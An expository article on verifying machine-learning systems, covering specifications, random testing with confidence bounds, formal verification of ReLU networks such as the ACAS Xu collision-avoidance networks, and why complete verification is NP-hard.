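# Verifying machine-learning systems by random testing and by mathematical proof

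## What is checked: systems, properties, tests and proofs

Verification means checking whether a computing system does what the people responsible for it require. Engineers have verified circuits and ordinary software for decades. Machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from training on data, are a newer subject and harder to verify. They accept far more inputs than anyone could try, and nobody can tell what they will do by reading their internal numbers.

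There are two main ways to verify a machine-learning system. One is to run it on many randomly drawn inputs and use the outputs to infer statistically how it behaves on inputs that weren't drawn. The other is to write the requirement as a mathematical statement about every input in some set and prove it from the arithmetic the system performs. Both require someone to first state precisely what the system must do, which is harder than it sounds.

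### Learned systems and neural networks

A programmer who writes a sorting routine spells out each step. The maker of a learned system instead supplies examples of inputs and their desired outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, said that programmers used to specify how a thing should happen and now specify what should happen. But the examples are only a "partial specification", because they settle the output only for the inputs they include. For every other input, the output depends on whatever regularities the training procedure found, which may not be the ones the system's makers had in mind.

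Developers usually rely on a good score on examples not used in training. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, point out that such a score measures average performance and can be high even when the worst case is terrible. In their example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, it labels the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

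Most work on verifying learned systems concerns neural networks. A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a whole layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of biases. Once training has set the weights and biases, evaluating the network is just arithmetic, and a proof applies to that arithmetic.

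The same paper has a toy network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y, in which the output always equals the input. Weights of 1 and −1 going into the hidden units, and 1 and −1 again coming out, will do it:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −7 it gives 0 − 7 = −7. Two trials are weak evidence that y always equals x. A proof needs two cases, which together cover every x. If x is zero or positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = 0 − (−x) = x. Many of the large verification programs essentially do the same thing, checking whether each ReLU is on or off.

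### The basic terms

The toy network is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A *specification*, or *property*, is a precise statement of which outputs a system may give for which inputs, such as "for every x from −10 to 10, y is at most 10". Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, so a system without one has, strictly speaking, no bugs, however surprising its behaviour. A *counterexample* is a concrete input on which the system violates the property, and one is enough to refute the property. For example, x = −7 is a counterexample to the property "y is never below −5".

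*Stochastic testing* means running the system on random inputs and drawing statistical conclusions. If x is drawn evenly between −10 and 10 and a failure means that y falls below −5, about one test in four will fail. That fraction is the *failure probability*, the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the system violate the property. If the property is "y is never below −9.999", the failure probability drops to 1 in 20,000, and a run of 1,000 random tests will miss the violation about 95 times in 100, even though the property is still false. After a run with no failures, a tester can justify only a *confidence bound*, which is a limit on the failure probability, computed so that the procedure is wrong at most a stated share of the time. *Falsification* is a directed search for a counterexample. Here it could keep changing x to lower y and reach x = −10 almost immediately,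 but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the property holds.

*Theorem proving*, in the broad sense useful for this subject, means any method that mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a set, whether a solver or a person builds the proof. The two-case argument above is an example. A *verifier* automates this work for networks. It takes a network and a property and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small trusted core then checks step by step.

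A *sound* verifier never returns "proved" when the property is false. A *complete* verifier always returns "proved" or "violated" if given enough time. Suppose a simple verifier tracks only the range of each quantity. If x is between −10 and 10, each hidden unit is between 0 and 10, so y is between −10 and 10, and the verifier correctly proves that y is at most 10. But it can't prove that y never differs from x by more than 1, even though this is true because y equals x. It tracks the two ranges separately, without the relation between x and y, so it can't rule out x = −10 with y = 10 and has to return "unknown". This verifier is sound but incomplete. The pair (−10, 10) is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that exists in the verifier's simplified model but not in the network. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) calls a tool's rejection of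 a correct program a false alarm. It treats soundness as a requirement on all formal methods but allows tools to be incomplete.

Not every tool that returns "proved" meets that requirement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest round of the field's yearly contest, includes an entrant named SobolBox. This tool samples a network, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and declares the property true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. These verdicts are test results, and the tool's description in the report calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

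### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have relied for years on a set of neural networks from aviation as a realistic example. All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft, which gives horizontal turn advice. Its developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware could hold it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to replace the table, and an array of 45 networks takes up less than 3 megabytes. The networks Katz and colleagues studied are an early prototype of that array.

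Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft itself (the "ownship") and another (the "intruder"). The previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, determine which of 45 networks is used. The other five quantities are the network's inputs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and it outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest.

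Earlier certification work on the system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which are defined at every point of a continuous space, not only at the simulated ones. They wrote down ten properties to prove. Informally, the third says that the system must not tell an aircraft that all is clear when another is coming straight at it. Writing this as a formula requires replacing "straight at it" with numbers.

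| Input | Unit | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | feet | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to the intruder, from own heading | radians | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own | radians | 3.10 or more (the maximum is π) |
| Own speed | feet per second | 980 or more |
| Intruder's speed | feet per second | 960 or more |

The intruder is therefore within about three and a half degrees of dead ahead, on a course within about two and a half degrees of exactly opposite. Call this region X. The condition on the outputs is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In symbols, for every input in X,

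min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear

Verifiers negate the property and look for an input in X at which y_clear is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. Such an input is a counterexample. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds. The competition's specification files also define the counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Urban and Miné set out the full problem that goes to a solver: the limits on the inputs, one equation for each layer's weighted sums, one for each layer's ReLUs, and the negated condition on the output.

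Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which they applied it, although some of their other properties failed. They left out the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a loss of vertical separation 60 seconds or more away, presumably because "clear" can be a sensible answer there. That exception is part of the specification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition keeps the ten properties as a benchmark but applies the first four to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems with the remaining six. Dropping the exception is harmless for comparing tools, but someone certifying an aircraft would want to restore it.

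Property 3 covers aircraft that approach each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second or more, from at most 1,800 feet. They are less than a second from meeting, and a turn of 3 degrees per second can achieve little in that time. A proof of property 3 therefore rules out one glaring kind of wrong advice, but proving that aircraft stay apart when they follow the advice requires a different kind of property.

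### Other kinds of property

The most common type of property in the research literature is *local robustness*, which requires a classifier's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. In Katz and colleagues' formulation, the network must assign x′ the same label as x whenever ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning that no coordinate of x′ differs from the corresponding coordinate of x by more than δ. The sloth photograph shows a failure of this property. Local robustness can be stated without defining a sloth, but for the same reason it doesn't check whether the original label was right, so a classifier that labels every picture "sloth" is perfectly robust. Distance in pixels also corresponds poorly to what people regard as a small change. One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe avoids this problem by feeding the classifier from a second network that produces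 slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The property then ranges over that generator's settings, so it covers only the slants the generator can draw, which are not necessarily all those that occur in handwriting.

Some requirements compare two runs of a network. For example, a database may use a network to estimate how many records a query will return, and the estimate should go up when the input does (*monotonicity*). Global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs anywhere to give similar outputs, also compares two runs. Katz and colleagues encoded it with two copies of the network and could prove it only for small networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification language could not express properties that involve applying a network more than once, but the second version, released in 2026, can. People had worked around such gaps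 by building parts of the requirement into the network itself. One benchmark on electric power grids did this because the first version had no sines and cosines.

When a network controls something, the requirement usually concerns *behaviour over time*. The network's output changes the state of the world, and the new state becomes the next input. If N is the network and f describes how the world responds, then sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, N(sₜ)). A typical property is that, from every starting state in some set, the state stays out of a forbidden region at every step up to a horizon T. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a controller that has to keep a car at a safe distance over some time horizon. Proving this requires f, a model of the car and the road, and the proof applies to the real car only as far as that model is accurate.

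An old method removes the horizon by using a function V of the state, which control engineers call a Lyapunov function. V is something like an energy and is lowest at the target. One proves that V falls at every step from every other state in a region whose boundary is a level of V. Paths that start inside then stay inside and converge to the target, so a proof about a single step covers all future time. One of the competition's benchmarks requires this kind of proof for the controller of a small flying vehicle. In that benchmark f is also a neural network, trained to approximate the vehicle's dynamics, so strictly the proof concerns the approximation.

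The last kind of property is a *limit on the failure probability*, P(an input drawn from D violates the property) ≤ p, where D is a stated distribution over inputs. Unlike the earlier properties, which all begin with "for every", this one allows counterexamples if they are rare, and it depends on D. For ACAS Xu, D would have to describe how encounters arise in the air, and the same network's failure probability could change if traffic patterns changed. A proof for a whole region needs no such assumption, but by itself it does not show how often an aircraft will be in that region. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, can switch to methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's developers say its probabilistic method scales better to larger networks and larger sets of inputs.

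### Wishes that have no formula yet

Every property so far either concerns quantities with units or compares one of a network's outputs with another. Many reasonable requirements do neither. "Brake for pedestrians" requires a formula that separates images containing a pedestrian from those that don't. Nobody has such a formula, which is largely why networks are trained for the task. The standard approach is to state a requirement for the whole vehicle instead, such as a minimum distance in metres between the car and any object. Distance is easy to define, but the proof is still difficult because it must now cover the road, the camera and the brakes as well as the network.

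Language is harder still. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark, safeNLP, motivated by two goals: that a chatbot should disclose that it is not human when a user asks, and that a medical chatbot should not give harmful advice. Its creators took sentences that a filter should recognise, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around each group of variants. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives the right class for every point in the box, and it does not cover the chatbot's reply. Verifiers can work on this property because it is a formula. However, the box contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside it.

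In a narrow domain, Kohli told Wiblin and Harris, people can state what they want in a narrow language, but it is unclear what language would be adequate for a system that can in principle solve any problem. Human language is the obvious candidate, and he suggested that people would need either a translator between the system's concepts and their own or a system whose concepts resemble theirs from the start. Kohli and colleagues hope that systems could begin with partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback. Even if they can, somebody would have to check that the learned specification captured what people meant.

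### One question or a whole space of questions

Even when a formula exists, there is a choice of how to check it. In the interview, Kohli compared ordinary testing to interviewing a person. The interviewer asks a few questions and judges the person by the answers, which works reasonably well because the interviewer is also human and has some idea of how people think. Judging a bird this way is trickier. With a neural network, the interviewer's assumptions no longer hold, and a slight change to a picture of a school bus can make the network label it an ostrich.

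His team therefore wanted to ask the network "a space of questions" instead of a single one, and to follow the whole space through the layers at once. A room, he said, contains infinitely many points, but six equations describe the four walls, floor and ceiling that enclose them. Similarly, the region of property 3 contains infinitely many encounters, but two limits on each of five inputs describe it completely. A verifier can pass that description through the network, which it could never do with all the points one at a time.

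The room analogy makes the method look slightly better than it is. A room keeps its shape, but a network can bend and fold a box of inputs into a set of outputs that has no short description. An incomplete verifier encloses that set in a simpler shape, which also includes outputs the network can't produce from those inputs. This is why the toy network above seemed able to turn −10 into 10.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Kohli and colleagues make the same point about learned models: no amount of testing can formally guarantee how one will behave. Tests can still show that failures are rare, which is often what a person needs to know. The exception is a system with so few possible inputs that someone can try every one, in which case the complete set of tests is a proof.

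## Why every behaviour cannot be checked one by one

Trying every input is possible only if there are few enough of them, and for most learned systems the numbers are hopeless.

### Counting the inputs

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255. With 784 pixels and 256 values for each, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

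Nearly all of these look like static, so a tester might reasonably consider only images that a person couldn't tell apart from one particular handwritten 7. If each pixel may go down by one step, stay the same or go up by one step, there are still up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴. The number is smaller in practice, because a pixel already at 0 can't go down. If every pixel were at one end of its scale, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10²³⁶, which is the number Pei, Wang and colleagues give in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, an overview of their testing and verification tools.

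Systems with fewer inputs still have too many possible combinations to check one by one. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts.

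Suppose a billion computers each run a billion tests per second, which is 10¹⁸ tests per second in total.

| Inputs to try | Number (at most) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five 32-bit numbers | 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10²² |
| One 28 by 28 image, each pixel changed by at most one step | 10³⁷⁴ | 4 × 10³⁴⁸ |
| Prompts of 100 tokens | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁷⁴ |
| All 28 by 28 greyscale images | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸⁶² |

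Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that a naive check of even an MNIST network would use up all the computation in the Universe without finishing. The table supports his claim. For comparison, the Universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

A tester could try a grid of evenly spaced inputs instead. The earlier ACAS Xu tests simulated 1.5 million encounters. A grid with that many inputs for one network would allow 17 values for each of the five quantities, since 17⁵ is about 1.4 million. Dividing the inputs among all 45 networks would allow only eight values per quantity. Even in property 3, where the distance varies by only 300 feet, 17 values are almost 19 feet apart. One of the imaginary computers could test a grid with 1,000 values per quantity, or 10¹⁵ points, in under twelve days, but the network could still give wrong outputs for inputs between those points.

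Interaction over time makes the count much larger. If a system can receive any of N inputs at each of T steps, there are Nᵀ possible sequences. An intruding aircraft that can turn left, turn right or fly straight each second has 3⁶⁰ possible courses in one minute, about 4 × 10²⁸, from each starting position. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations with ten prompts of 100 tokens each, even before counting the chatbot's replies, which also vary if it picks its words partly at random. The count multiplies like this only when each step adds something that earlier steps did not determine. If a controller and its surroundings follow fixed rules, the starting state determines everything that follows.

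### Why ordinary software is easier to divide up

Ordinary programs also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, yet people test them with some success. Suppose a ticket machine charges half price to passengers under 16. Its program compares the age with 16 and then takes one of two paths. A tester who can read the program knows that it treats a 3-year-old exactly like a 12-year-old. Testing 15 and 16, and perhaps one more age on each side, gives good reason to trust the machine for all other ages.

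Software engineers often measure how thorough their tests are by statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Pei and colleagues point out that this measure is meaningless for a neural network, because any single input can run all of its statements. The sloth photograph and its altered copy, which the classifier labelled a race car, go through the same multiplications and additions, so the code does not show where the label will change.

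Ordinary software with many parts also has a huge number of possible states. Ten parts with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combined states, and twenty such parts have 10²⁰, which is known as the *state explosion* problem. Donaldson (2026) reviews ways to reduce the number of cases to check. Abstraction discards details that don't matter to the property. Symmetry reduction treats states as the same if they differ only by swapping identical parts. Partial-order reduction skips redundant orderings of steps that don't affect each other.

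These methods all depend on structure, and some systems have more of it than others. If ten identical processes are all connected to one another, symmetry reduction can merge up to 3,628,800 arrangements into one. If the same ten form a ring, the reduction grows only linearly with the number of processes, and in a system without symmetry the method doesn't help at all. Even after partial-order reduction, the number of states usually still grows exponentially with the number of parts.

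Training gives the units of a network different weights, so usually few of them are interchangeable. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, are a partial exception. Kohli said that one can tell from their design alone that shifting an image won't change the answer, though in practice this is often only approximately true. But designers build in that symmetry deliberately, and most of what a network learns has no such explanation.

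### Counting the cases inside a network

ReLU networks do, however, have an exact equivalent of the paths through a program. An input's *activation pattern* is the full list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for that input. All inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear formula (a weighted sum plus a constant). In the toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), positive and negative inputs have different patterns, which is why the proof needed two cases.

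Testing one input per pattern isn't enough, because a linear formula can cross a limit partway through a group of inputs. A computer can check the whole group by linear programming, a fast, standard method for problems made up of linear equations and inequalities. In principle, one could prove a property by checking every pattern this way, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

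Most of these patterns can't occur, because the network has only five inputs. In a network with two inputs, each pair of input values can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. For each unit in the first layer, a straight line separates the points where the unit is on from those where it is off. Three lines divide the paper into at most seven pieces, each with one pattern, so three units can show at most seven of their eight conceivable patterns. Fifty lines make at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 pieces, while fifty units have about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns.

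The terms in that sum count the ways to choose none, one or two of the fifty lines. With five inputs, the sum goes up to choices of five:

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

Inside each of these pieces the first layer is linear, so each second-layer unit again switches along a flat boundary. Fifty such units can divide the piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. If the 300 units form six layers of 50, the total is at most 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸. This is Montúfar's upper bound, which *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) quotes and then tightens.

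Having few inputs therefore cuts the number of cases by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, but 1.8 × 10³⁸ cases remain. Checking them at 10¹⁸ per second would take 5.6 trillion years, about 400 times the age of the Universe. The actual rate would be far lower, because each case requires solving a linear program, which takes much longer than running the network once.

Actual networks may have far fewer pieces than this maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that, in networks with randomly distributed weights, the average number of pieces does not grow exponentially with the number of layers. This average doesn't give the count for a particular trained network, which is difficult to find. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call full enumeration "prohibitive" and estimate the number from a sample of activation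 patterns.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

In practice, solvers avoid going through most of the pieces by ruling out many cases at once. But there is strong reason to believe that no method can do this quickly for every network.

The reason comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An *NP-complete* problem is a problem in NP that a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

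Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Both proofs start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each variable in a set of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can be made true or false so that all the clauses hold.

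To turn this clause into part of a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not b" becomes 1 − b. The clause holds if at least one of its three terms is 1. Katz and colleagues compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)) = 1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

The clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. Then b − a − c = 1 and the result is 0. For the other seven combinations, b − a − c is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. Without the ReLU, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 would give 3, and one clause could make up for others that fail. Because the ReLU limits each result to 0 or 1, the results for a puzzle with m clauses add up to m only when all of them hold.

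However, a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which can make a puzzle with no solution appear solved. For example, one can write eight clauses with a, b and c by negating some, all or none of them. Every true-or-false choice makes exactly one of them false, so the puzzle has no solution. But at a = b = c = ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gives 1.

Katz and colleagues knew about this problem and added a small piece of network to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange showed that it excluded nothing: every value from 0 to 1 passed its check. (Katz and colleagues later made their own repair.) Sälzer and Lange's replacement uses |x − ½|, the distance of x from one half, which two ReLUs can compute as ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½). Between 0 and 1, this reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. For the single clause, the whole network is

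y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(b − a − c)

For inputs from 0 to 1, y can't exceed 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if each input is exactly 0 or 1 and the clause holds. The property "y is always below 1.5" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and any counterexample is a solution. For n variables and m clauses, the same method gives a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, and the limit on y becomes n/2. A verifier that could quickly decide every property of every such network could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

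The other gap concerned the evidence for a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues hadn't shown that a violating input, the obvious evidence, can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which states which units are on. Given that pattern, linear programming can quickly determine whether a matching violating input exists. So verification is fast, in the theoretical sense, for networks with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that without ReLUs or other activation functions the whole problem reduces to linear programming, so the difficulty comes from the on-off choices.

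Strictly, NP-completeness applies to the question of whether any input violates the property. The opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there may be no comparably short evidence that a property holds, and a proof may have to list a huge number of cases.

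### What hardness means for real networks

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless someone finds a fast method for all NP problems, every complete verifier will be slow on some family of networks. Researchers have looked for conditions that would exclude these families, but several natural candidates fail to do so.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. Such narrow networks can still behave in complicated ways if they are deep. As x goes from 0 to 1, the formula 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. Thirty of these folds in a row use only sixty ReLUs but divide the interval into more than a billion pieces.

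*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard when a little random noise is added to exact weights, such as the 1s and ½s above. The proof starts from 3-SAT puzzles in which either all the clauses can hold together or at least a tenth of them always fail. In the corresponding networks, the difference between a safe and an unsafe maximum output grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate but, at a standard deviation of 1/2048 per weight, remains smaller. The noise changes the right answer with a probability below 0.04%, so a verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give a fast randomised method for all NP problems. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

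Checking is harder still when a network runs repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies the worst output of a small network that repeatedly receives its own output as input. Even estimating this output is NP-hard if the time allowed may grow with the number of steps. If the number of steps is written in ordinary digits, so that ten digits can specify a billion steps, the problem provably has no fast algorithm. With no limit on the steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

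We cannot predict from this how long a particular check will take. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have a fixed size and were not built to encode puzzles. To check property 3 on 42 of them, Katz and colleagues' solver split a problem into cases 52,080 times, about 1,240 times per network, and finished in under eight hours of computing time. It ran out of time checking another property on a single network of the same size. Difficulty evidently depends on more than size, and it is hard to know in advance which checks will finish. The yearly competition therefore sets a time limit for every problem, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours.

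Kohli compared verifying a network to the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop. No algorithm can answer that question for all programs, but engineers have good tools that answer it for many of the programs they write. The comparison is a fair reason to try to verify a network, but a verifier may still time out or return "unknown" on the particular network that someone needs to approve.

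### Where exhaustive checking works

Some systems have few enough inputs to check them all. A network that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can test almost instantly. A network that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, which would take a little over four seconds at a billion tests per second. (This doesn't contradict the hardness result for single inputs, which allows an input to have any number of digits.) With two 32-bit numbers, testing at the same rate would take 585 years. Researchers have checked a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, both by trying every input and by proof.

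An image can also have few possible changes if a single setting controls all its pixels. Adding the same whole number to every pixel's brightness allows at most 511 shifts, from −255 to 255. If the shift can be at most one step, there are three images to test, compared with up to 10³⁷⁴ when each pixel varies independently.

Pei and colleagues' tool VeriVis can check every rotation of an image, even though an angle can take infinitely many values, because stored images have whole-number pixel values and positions. As the angle increases slightly, the rotated picture usually stays exactly the same, then changes when some pixel takes its value from a different place. Testing one angle between each pair of successive changes therefore covers every angle. An image with n pixels needs at most n³ tests. A 28 by 28 image needs at most about 480 million, which would take half a second at a billion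 tests per second. A 224 by 224 image could need up to 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which would take about 35 hours.

The result is a proof, but only for one stored image and for rotation as the software performs it, which is not quite the same as tilting a camera. Pei and colleagues hope that a guarantee for the images they check will extend to similar images. They rely on the usual machine-learning assumption that the chosen images are representative. That assumption is statistical, and checking more angles of the same image does not support it.

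## How much evidence random tests give

When a system has too many possible inputs to check, a few thousand random tests are often enough to show that it rarely fails.

### The procedure and the 3/n rule

Before running any tests, a tester fixes the input distribution D, the criterion for passing, and the number of tests n. The tester then draws n inputs independently from D, runs the system on each, counts the failures, and computes a confidence bound from the count.

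Suppose nothing fails. Call the unknown failure probability p. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, and because the draws are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean run would take a lot of luck. The tester therefore looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% confidence bound. For more than a few dozen tests it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

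By similar reasoning, the chance that n tests reveal a fault is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows this chance for a system that fails once in 1,000 inputs.

| Tests | Bound after no failures | 3/n | Chance of seeing at least one failure if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
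| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 99.995% |

A thousand tests will therefore miss a one-in-a-thousand fault more than a third of the time.

The procedure gives a bound below the true p at most one time in 20. The chance that p lies below the bound in a particular case also depends on how plausible the different values of p were beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

If some tests fail, the tester can compute an exact 95% interval for the failure probability, called the Clopper-Pearson interval. For x failures in n tests, the lower limit is the failure probability at which x or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the one at which x or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Because the method splits the 5% chance of error between the two limits, the upper limit is about 3.7/n when no tests fail. Either a one-sided or a two-sided limit is fine if the tester chooses it in advance.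 *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

The number of tests also has to stay fixed. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling turns up four harmful answers, and the interval jumps after each one. A tester who finds a failure near the end and keeps testing until the limit looks acceptable again has given the system extra chances to pass, so the 5% no longer holds.

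### Why the number of possible inputs drops out

Neither formula contains the number of possible inputs. To show that a system fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, whether the system takes two 8-bit numbers or any of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

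Random testing doesn't show where the failures are or how many there are. For example, 10³⁷⁴ images differ from a given handwritten 7 by at most one brightness step per pixel. If a tester draws 3,000 of them uniformly at random and the classifier passes every test, as many as 10³⁷¹ images in the full set could still make it fail.

The number of tests needed depends on p instead. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

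### One failure in a billion hours

For some systems, even one failure in a million is far too many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyze the consequences for software in aircraft and other dangerous machines.

The most often quoted requirement for airliners, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement officially excluded software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable.

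If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that a system runs for t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/t. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines running day and night. Butler and Finelli chose a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met that target, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

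Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a system has run without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they found that after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another t₀ hours is therefore only one half, even if t₀ is a billion. Someone who wants to be able to give a system an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe before testing that it will run that long.

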